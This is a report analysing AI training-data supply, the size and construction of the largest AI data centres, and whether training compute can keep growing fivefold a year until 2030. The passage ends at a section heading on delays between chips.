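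Meta's Llama 3 8B is an extreme case, with roughly 1,900 training tokens per parameter according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Its 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens imply 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. At the Chinchilla ratio, Meta could have used the same compute to train a model with 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. That model would have had a lower loss, but generating each token would have taken nearly ten times as much compute.

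| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Tokens per parameter used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 16 trillion | 40 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion of 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion of 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 670 |

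The largest of the three Llama models is closest to the Chinchilla ratio. Going far beyond that ratio is expensive for a model that already takes most of a lab's training budget.

The last two models in the table are sparse, so their ratio of tokens to parameters depends on which parameters one counts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 670 tokens for each parameter that processes a given token, but only 21 for each parameter in the whole model. Pre-training it took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model of the same total size that used every parameter for every token would have needed 33 times as much. Sparsity tends to bring a data shortage closer because each token takes less compute to process, so the same compute can get through far more text.

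### When public text could run out

The best-known forecast is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024). The revised version starts from the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. Once the uncertainty in each number is included, the median estimate is 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

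They then adjusted the 510 trillion tokens for quality and repetition. Much of the web is spam, duplicates or poorly written text, and they judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of it (after removing duplicates) without making their models noticeably worse. Developers can also train on the same text several times, and they treated this as equivalent to having three to five times as much text. Middle values of 20% and 3.9 give about 100 trillion tokens of good text, equivalent to about 400 trillion for training. Epoch AI usually gives the stock as roughly 300 trillion.

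For demand, Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections. One extended the past growth of datasets, which they measured at 2.4-fold a year, from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. That gives 58 trillion in 2026 and 330 trillion in 2028. The other started from projected compute and applied the Chinchilla ratio:

tokens = √(20 × compute ÷ 6)

In the median case, demand for training data would match the available supply in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. The largest training run would then use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If developers used five times the Chinchilla ratio of training data to parameters, this would happen about a year earlier, when the largest run would use 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

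Estimates of the size of the web span a very wide range, but this has a limited effect on the date when training text could run out. When datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock of text delays that date by only nine or ten months.

Nothing since 2024 has clearly confirmed or refuted the forecast. If the largest training run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in early 2027 and 5 × 10²⁸ around May 2028, which fits the forecast well. Disclosed datasets have 33 to 36 trillion tokens, fewer than the 58 trillion projected for 2026. But that is already about a third of the estimated 100 trillion tokens of good public text, so a lab could triple its dataset before it had to rely on repeating data.

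Researchers increasingly write as though the data shortage has arrived. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, argue that high-quality data is now a tighter limit than compute, especially in mathematics, code and languages with little written text. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) also describes a new data-constrained period. Both papers propose methods for coping with scarce data but don't measure how much text the leading labs have left, so they are weak evidence about when the shortage begins. They do suggest that high-quality text is running short before text in general.

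### Getting more from the same text

Repetition is the simplest response, and the forecast already assumes it. The standard result comes from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that up to four passes over a dataset are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. Their formula for the value of repeated data is

effective tokens = U × (1 + k × (1 − e^(−R/k)))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and k is a constant fitted to experiments. However many passes a lab makes, the effective dataset can't exceed 1 + k times the original. Villalobos and colleagues quote a ceiling of between 3 and 15 times. At a ceiling of 15, four passes are worth 3.7 passes over fresh text, and 16 passes are worth about 10.

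Lovelace and colleagues found that this formula is too optimistic when a model makes many passes over the same data, because it doesn't account for the harm that repetition can do. A model can overfit, which means it starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. They trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes, and found that each additional pass did more damage than the last. The damage was greater for larger models and smaller datasets.

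They then used three formulas to choose a model size and number of passes over the data, given 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The original Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new, led to a model with 700 million parameters and ten passes. Muennighoff and colleagues' version led to 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the new formula led to 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The last model predicted text best but would also cost the most to run, so a lab short of data may have to give up some of the savings from using a smaller model.

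Other methods use more compute to get more out of each token. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repetition, larger models, stronger regularisation (methods that discourage memorising) and ensembling (training several models separately and averaging their predictions). Together, these could match the best result of an ordinary approach with 5.17 times less data. A single model an eighth of the ensemble's size, trained to imitate it, kept most of the benefit of ensembling. Training several full-sized models still takes a lot of compute, and *q0* (2026) tries to avoid this by taking the members of the ensemble from different points in a single training run.

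These results are encouraging, but the experiments were tiny. The researchers measured the 5.17-fold saving with 200 million tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's dataset is 165,000 times as large. They predict that the saving will hold for larger datasets, but nobody outside the leading labs can easily check this prediction.

Developers already train on some of their data more than once. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) describes a run of 23.5 trillion tokens that included two separate 10-trillion-token samples from the same collection and two passes over a carefully chosen set of 1 trillion tokens. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) shows that as data becomes more expensive, the cheapest way to reach a given performance shifts towards smaller datasets and more passes, so higher data prices may encourage more repetition.

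### Images, video and private text

Models can also learn from images and video. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the Chinese lab Moonshot further trained its Kimi K2 model on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and visual data. Moonshot found that training on the two together improved the model's abilities with both, and that mixing in a small share of images early worked better than adding many late.

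Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the images on the web are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens of text and the videos to 1,350 trillion. Adding both to the 510 trillion tokens of web text would make the stock about four times as large. At 2.4-fold annual growth in training data, the larger stock would last only about a year and a half longer, even if video were as useful for training a language model as the equivalent amount of text.

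Using private text would delay a data shortage by about as long. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion (10¹⁵) tokens, but training on private messages would seriously breach privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. The text is also split among competing companies, and much of it is probably lower quality than ordinary web pages.

### Making new data with compute

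By early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. But a model trained on the output of earlier models can lose the rarer parts of human language, and over several generations its writing becomes more uniform and less realistic. Researchers call this model collapse. Mixing in human text or making the generated text more varied reduces the problem. DeepSeek filters mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data to limit model collapse.

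Labs have had more success with synthetic data that they produce deliberately. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot used such data to get more training value out of scarce, high-quality text, and generated examples of a model using tools to carry out tasks. DeepSeek added data from AI agents in the later part of pre-training to improve its models' coding.

The most reliable synthetic data comes from tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as writing a program that must pass tests or a proof that software can verify. The developer can discard the wrong answers, so the training data can be better than the model's average output. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that this had worked for games, mathematics and programming, but that it was unclear whether it would work where answers are harder to check. Reinforcement learning has since become a major part of training. *How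 Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot trained its newest model on agent tasks in 51 million sandboxes, which are virtual computers where the model can run code without affecting anything else.

All this takes a lot of compute, even though generating a token takes only a third as much as pre-training on it. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro generated 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used to train it, that would take 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the lab kept only the best tenth of the output, it would have to generate ten times as much to get a dataset of that size, using more than three times the compute of pre-training. Kimi K3 takes even more compute per token because it has 104 billion active parameters (*Kimi K3*, 2026). If each of the 51 million sandboxes hosted one attempt of 100,000 tokens, generating the attempts would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, before any training on them.

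### What this means for chip controls

Data would be a poor target for export controls. At 4 bytes a token, 33 trillion tokens take up about 130 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large hard drives. Most of the text is public anyway. DeepSeek says its two main sources of pre-training data are information freely available on the internet and data licensed from other organisations. Developers also share datasets across borders. About 70% of the text used to train Motif 3 came from Nemotron, a collection from the American company Nvidia.

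Chinese labs do not seem to be short of text. At the Chinchilla ratio, a model with Grok 4's training compute would need about 41 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's dataset is not much smaller, although its pre-training used about a fiftieth of that compute.

A shortage of text could weaken chip controls if labs found no good substitute. If compute grows fivefold a year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would run short of text about 17 months after the leader. During that time, the leader's extra chips would bring smaller gains in pre-training, and the other lab could catch up.

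Synthetic data and reinforcement learning have the opposite effect. They let the lab with more chips produce more training data, so its lead in compute remains valuable after public text runs out. Moonshot has published the software that runs its sandboxes, but anyone using it on the same scale still needs the chips. This effect is probably the stronger one, since labs are already spending heavily on reinforcement learning while the shortage of text is still mostly a forecast. But it is limited because generated text is as easy to copy as any other, and a lab with few chips can train on the answers of a rival's model through distillation.

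## How large are the biggest AI clusters, and what is planned?

At the end of November 2026, the largest known AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about as much computing capacity as 1.5 million H100s. It belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The record in September 2024 was about 100,000 H100s. Companies are building several larger sites for late 2027 and 2028, but most of the big projects of the past year opened later than expected.

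### What a large site consists of

Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one AI data centre if they are close together (usually within 10 kilometres), share an owner or operator, and contain AI chips. The site in Abilene, Texas, has eight matching buildings and is part of Stargate, a construction programme that OpenAI runs with the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, each building needs 103 megawatts for its computing equipment, which includes about 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Chillers outside the buildings remove the heat. A 1-gigawatt substation connects the site to the grid, and on-site gas turbines generate more power.

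Other sites are more spread out. Meta's Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, uses ordinary data centres, space in other companies' buildings and weatherproof tents throughout a business park. SpaceXAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster.

One site can hold several clusters. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, all use Colossus 2. A cluster can also extend over several sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that connects the company's Fairwater sites so they can train models together. The two Fairwater sites that are running have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents combined, still fewer than Colossus 2. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Amazon's Project Rainier, which serves Anthropic, covers three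 states and that most of its chips were doing inference in late 2025.

A training run using all of Colossus 2 for 100 days, at 40% utilisation and with 8-bit numbers, would reach about 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times the estimate for Grok 4.

### How outsiders estimate a site's size

From above, an AI data centre looks much like a warehouse, except that it has cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators and a substation nearby. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers get from the cooling equipment to the power supply:

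- IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is what the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of total facility power to IT power at peak load. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

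The researchers estimate a cooling unit's capacity from visible features, such as the number and width of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which gave an estimated capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the water flow through the towers, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

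Permits are also useful because companies have to report their backup diesel generators, which pollute the air, to local authorities. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak power, though this match is becoming less reliable at the largest sites.

Epoch AI then uses a site's power to estimate how many chips it has. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI assumes it is the type the site's owner was buying about three months before the site opened. The estimate for Colossus 2 is better than most because SpaceX gave chip counts in a stock-market filing, including 110,000 GB200s in the first cluster.

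Epoch AI's estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A site listed at 1,000 megawatts could therefore easily have 750 or 1,350. The worst errors come from misidentifying equipment. Epoch AI's first calculation for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin gave 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for the building, because the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible cooling units, so estimates for them rely on permits, building timelines and company statements.

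In late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. It estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The missing capacity is probably mostly in smaller sites, because Epoch looks for the largest ones first.

### The largest sites in late 2026

| Site | Chip owner | Users | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
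|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
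| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | 369 | 446,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, because its Amazon Trainium2 chips perform about two-thirds as much computation per megawatt as the Blackwell chips at the other sites. With Blackwell chips, New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts would support about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

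New Carlisle was also the largest site by power until recently. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, ranked it above Colossus 2, which then had 946 megawatts. Colossus 2's current lead in power is 20%, well within the usual error. Its 45% lead in computing capacity over Abilene is more certain, since companies have disclosed chip counts for both sites.

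Some of these figures are partly projections. Oracle confirmed in September that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, and Epoch AI estimated from the pace of construction that the last two would start by November. The Prometheus figure assumes that two gas power plants were finished on schedule.

Rankings also depend on whether nearby campuses are counted as one site. SemiAnalysis ranks two groups of Google campuses first, one around Omaha and one around Columbus, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. Epoch AI lists many of the same campuses separately, so none of them comes near the top of its table.

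### How fast the record has grown

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,110,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

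In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted a trend to the record and found that it was growing 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months. The record has kept to that pace since. It grew almost 15-fold from September 2024 to November 2026, which is also 3.3-fold a year.

The fit used only ten observations. When Epoch AI varied the sizes and dates at random within their likely errors, 90% of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Two of the ten were for Prometheus, which Epoch AI then believed had held the record twice in early 2026. Epoch AI's revised figures put Prometheus behind New Carlisle throughout that period.

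Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth of 2.3-fold a year. The remaining growth in capacity, about 1.4-fold a year, came from chips that do more computation per watt.

Growth was also slower over a longer period. Researchers who compiled public data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. Two years at that rate would multiply capacity by 6, compared with 11 at the recent rate. Still, 2.5-fold is within the range of Epoch AI's simulations, so growth may not have sped up. The recent trend also covers just over two years, and it begins when the AI investment boom started to produce finished data centres.

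### What companies are building now

The table gives each site's expected size once the listed phase is complete. For the three sites already running, that size includes the existing buildings.

| Site | Chip owner | User | Expected date | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | Feb 2027 | 1,531 | 1.8 million | $58 billion |
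| Goodnight, Texas | Google (speculative) | Google DeepMind (speculative) | Oct 2027 | 1,006 | 2.0 million | $38 billion |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Meta (speculative) | Meta (speculative) | Nov 2027 | 1,133 | 2.3 million | $43 billion |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | Jan 2028 | 1,632 | 4.1 million | $62 billion |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 (likely) | OpenAI | Early 2028 | 1,000 | 2.0 million | $38 billion |
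| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | March 2028 | 1,925 | 1.7 million | $73 billion |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | May 2028 | 2,263 | 4.5 million | $86 billion |

Google's role at Goodnight is more certain than the table suggests. Google told Cleanview, which tracks data centre projects, that it is developing the campus with Crusoe, the firm that built Abilene.

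Epoch AI's November 2026 summary of trends still gave 3.7 million H100-equivalents for Hyperion, but its more detailed page, *Meta Hyperion*, updated in September, gives 4.1 million. With the larger figure, the record cluster size would grow 3.1-fold a year between September 2024 and January 2028, slightly slower than so far. This growth rate alone doesn't establish whether training compute can keep growing fivefold a year.

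Much of the planned increase depends on new chips. Hyperion would have only 1.3 times as much power as Colossus 2 has now, but 2.8 times the computing capacity. The projections assume these sites will get newer chips such as Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, which would give Hyperion about 2,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt. If Meta had to fill Hyperion with Blackwell chips, it would have about 2 million H100-equivalents in total.

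This has already happened in the projections for Cedar Rapids, a campus that the developer QTS is building. On 30 October, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded a cut in the site's projected capacity from 3.7 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, with no change in its power. The cut was mainly because Epoch AI now expects about half the chips to be Blackwell-generation B300s.

Stargate UAE's chip supply also depends on US companies getting permission to export the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* cites reported agreements that would let Oracle or G42, an Emirati technology company, acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Epoch AI's estimates for Cedar Rapids imply that a B300 equals about 2.5 H100s and a Rubin chip nearly 9. At those rates, one year's allowance of B300s and two years' allowance of Rubin chips would total about 2.0 million H100-equivalents, the same as the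 projection for early 2028. A delay in any of these shipments would probably delay the site.

### Announced, under construction and operating

Companies plan to build much more capacity than they are running. OpenAI's target for Stargate is 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found that the seven US sites total more than 9 gigawatts of facility power, due by 2029. In April 2026, 0.3 gigawatts was operating, all of it at Abilene. Abilene has since grown to about 1.2 gigawatts, around an eighth of the total. Most of the rest is due at the end of 2028, including 2.2 gigawatts in New Mexico and 2 gigawatts in Shackelford County, Texas. Together, the seven sites could power the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, as much AI computing capacity as the world had at the end of 2025.

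Meta says Hyperion, its site in Louisiana, will have 5 gigawatts of capacity when complete. It has requested about 1.8 gigawatts from the grid, and Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence that the site will go beyond that. Nothing there is operating yet, although several buildings had roofs by April 2026.

News reports often blur the difference between planned and operating capacity. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) reported that Abilene was operational and could deliver 5.5 gigawatts. At the time, one building was running, with about 0.1 gigawatts. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) described New Carlisle as fully operational in October 2025, when seven of its 30 planned buildings were running.

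### How long a site takes to build, and what it costs

Epoch AI estimates that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about 2.1 years, measured from the first land clearing or construction work until the facility can draw 1 gigawatt. When it has no better information, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, provided that its cooling and power equipment are in place.

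The sites that have passed 1 gigawatt fit this estimate fairly well. Colossus 2 took about 15 months, New Carlisle 25 and Abilene 29. SpaceXAI saved time at Colossus 2 by starting with an existing building. Build times also depend on the starting date used. DataCenterNews counts construction at New Carlisle from September 2024, seven months after Epoch AI saw land clearing in satellite images, which would cut the build time from 25 months to 18.

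An AI cluster typically costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. The cost per gigawatt of facility power is about $30 billion. Epoch AI's November 2025 figure of $44 billion was per gigawatt of server power, which leaves out some of the computing equipment. Epoch AI puts IT power at 1.14 times server power, so the older figure converts to about $39 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and costs have hardly changed.

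At this rate, Colossus 2 in its present form cost around $47 billion, compared with about $5.5 billion for the 100,000 H100s that held the record in September 2024. Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for every site, so its figures can't show whether one company builds more cheaply than another. Announced investments may leave out the chips. QTS's *Data Center Campus* gives $10 billion for Cedar Rapids, which is less than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. It is closer to the cost of the land and buildings alone, which would be about $14 billion at the typical rate.

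### How reliable the plans have been

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five sites would reach 1 gigawatt of facility power. The outcomes below come from its later timelines, with IT power converted to facility power where necessary.

| Site | Forecast | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Jan 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | Feb 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | Around 0.8–0.9 GW in Nov 2026 | More than 8 months |
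| Prometheus | May 2026 | Around 0.8–0.9 GW in Nov 2026 | More than 6 months |
| Abilene | July 2026 | Nov 2026 | 4 months |

All five missed their dates. Epoch AI's forecast of Colossus 2's total capacity was much more accurate. It was for 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the site had 1.475 million by the end of November. The site caught up quickly, growing from 556,000 in April to 1.1 million in mid-June, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

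Prometheus is behind schedule mainly because of its power supply. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes drone images from August 2026 in which 12 tents at the northern end looked finished but still needed power plants. In June, Epoch AI had expected the site to reach 1 million H100-equivalents by October. It now expects 989,000 in July 2027. The last six tents depend on a power plant due in the third quarter of 2028.

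Microsoft has changed its plans for its Wisconsin data center more than once. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces 'world's most powerful' AI data center* described a site with three buildings, due in early 2026. The first building opened in April 2026, a month later than Epoch AI had forecast. Microsoft had paused work on the second phase in January 2025, and it later replaced that part of the design with nine new buildings. In *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, Epoch AI now expects the site to be completed in May 2028, eight months later than the 2025 forecast, with 4.5 million H100-equivalents instead of 5 million.

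Epoch AI still forecasts that Hyperion's first phase will open in January 2028, as it did in 2025. The unchanged date is only weak evidence that the forecast is reliable, because the hardest part of the work, installing and powering the chips, has yet to come. In 2025, Epoch AI forecast 5 million H100-equivalents for the finished site. It now forecasts 4.1 million for the first phase alone, so it isn't clear that the planned site has shrunk.

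Goodnight is also running late. A regulatory filing gave a date of September 2026 for the first building, but in July Epoch AI's *Goodnight* estimated that it would open in December. Stargate UAE was due to open its first 200 megawatts by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder. In mid-November, Epoch AI still listed the whole site as under construction.

Planned projects can also move from one company to another. OpenAI had intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt project. In such cases the data centre still gets built, and only the forecast for a particular lab is wrong.

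Some of the apparent delays are errors in Epoch AI's estimates. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI counted four buildings at Abilene as running in April 2026, until a post by Oracle implied that only two were. The researchers had judged the buildings by their appearance from above, but a building can look finished before the chips inside are working.

A four-month delay is short for a project of this size, but it matters when the record cluster size grows 3.3-fold a year. If every leading site opened four months late, the largest at any given date would be a third smaller than planned.

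## Can compute keep growing at this rate until 2030?

Training compute could keep growing fivefold a year until about 2028, but probably not until 2030. One test is whether the largest planned data centre could host the training run that the trend calls for. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. If Meta used the whole site for 100 days at 40% utilisation, the run would take

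3.7 million × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP

January 2028 is two and a half years after Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At fivefold growth a year, the record by then would be 5^2.5 ≈ 56 times as high, or 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The Hyperion run falls short of that by a factor of 2.2. Epoch AI's more detailed estimate for the site, 4.1 million, would cut the shortfall to a factor of 2.0. The trend is also uncertain, and growth of fourfold to sixfold a year would put the record between 1.6 and 4.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

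Meta could close the gap in several ways:

- **A longer run.** Training for about 220 days instead of 100 would be enough. That is just over seven months, within the limit of roughly nine months on useful run length.
- **Lower precision.** With 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, the same chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, though the extra operations may be worth less.
- **Several sites.** The run would need 8.1 million H100-equivalents. Besides Hyperion's 3.7 million, Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that four smaller Meta sites would have 0.8 million, Prometheus 1.0 million and Cedar Rapids, which may also be Meta's, 3.5 million. Epoch AI has since cut the Cedar Rapids figure to 2.3 million, which brings the total to 7.8 million. A run using every chip at all these sites would take about 104 days.

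A lab can't keep repeating the gains from longer runs and lower precision. Once it trains for nine months with 8-bit numbers, most further growth has to come from more or better chips. The table shows what a record model released in January 2030 would need, assuming an 8.6-month run with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. Power and cost are for chips as efficient as Nvidia's Rubin, at the current $38 billion per gigawatt.

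| Growth per year since Grok 4 | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost of the clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7 × 10²⁸ | 3.9 million | 1.6 GW | $60 billion |
| 4× | 2.6 × 10²⁹ | 14 million | 5.7 GW | $220 billion |
| 5× | 7 × 10²⁹ | 39 million | 16 GW | $590 billion |

A site about the size of Hyperion would be enough at threefold growth, but at fivefold growth one run would need about twice as many chips as the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

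### A forecast from 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. It took the trend at the time to be fourfold growth a year and examined what might interrupt it. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, training compute grew by an average of 3.9-fold a year, close to that rate.

The forecast gives less support to fivefold growth. Starting from Grok 4, training compute would have to grow 3.8-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by January 2030, or 3.0-fold a year to reach it by the end of 2030. At fivefold growth, the largest training run would pass that level in the spring of 2029.

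| Limit | Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) | Evidence since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1.2 GW running, 2.3 GW planned for May 2028 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | OpenAI plans more than 10 GW in total in 2027 |
| Chips available for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | New computing capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year |
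| Delays between chips | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Little new public evidence |

Epoch AI also considered the supply of training data, but thought power would probably run short first, followed by chips.

### Electricity

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a 2030 training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training needed 27 megawatts including cooling and other overheads. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as energy-efficient by then, 8-bit training to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's training did, or 6 gigawatts.

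How much power one company could get for a training run depended on how much US data centres grew. Epoch AI projected that their capacity would rise from 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, with 60 used for ordinary computing and 30 for AI. The company with the most AI capacity might have a third of it, and could use 80% of that share, or 8 gigawatts, for one run.

This projection now looks too cautious. It implies that the largest company would have about 10 gigawatts in 2030, but OpenAI expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. In November 2026, the 99 AI sites that Epoch AI tracks had 15.7 gigawatts and perhaps half of the world's AI computing capacity, so the world total may be above 30 gigawatts. If about half of that is in the United States, the country is already halfway to the figure projected for 2030.

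In a later white paper with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The first table's figures for fourfold and fivefold growth both fall within that range.

Cost is unlikely to limit the power supply. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that supplying the electricity, including new power plants, would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. Time is a bigger problem. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but new plants had recently been waiting an average of five years for a grid connection, and transmission lines typically take about ten. Companies avoid some of this waiting by generating power on site, but that can also be slow, as the delays at Prometheus show. Electricity shortages are therefore more likely to delay large training runs by months than to prevent them.

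### Chips and memory

In 2024 Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, had plenty of capacity to make the processors, since two million H100s would take only about 5% of its output on the relevant production lines. The bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Even so, Epoch AI's median projection was 100 million H100-equivalents available for training by 2030, enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

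The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 and reached about 20 million H100-equivalents, counting every chip sold. Growth now seems to be slowing. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the stock was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year, but by November it had grown 2.6-fold over the previous year.

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

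Memory is still a likely bottleneck. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts it at 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. But manufacturers can increase output fast. Epoch AI found that Broadcom shipped TPUs, Google's own AI chips, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips.

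If new capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the world will have around 345 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. A training run on the fivefold trend would need 39 million, or 11% of that. Manufacturing limits alone would therefore not stop such a run if buyers keep spending more. New capacity should grow 2.5-fold a year if spending rises 70% and chip price-performance improves 1.49-fold each year (1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5).

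### Delays between chips, and runs over several sites

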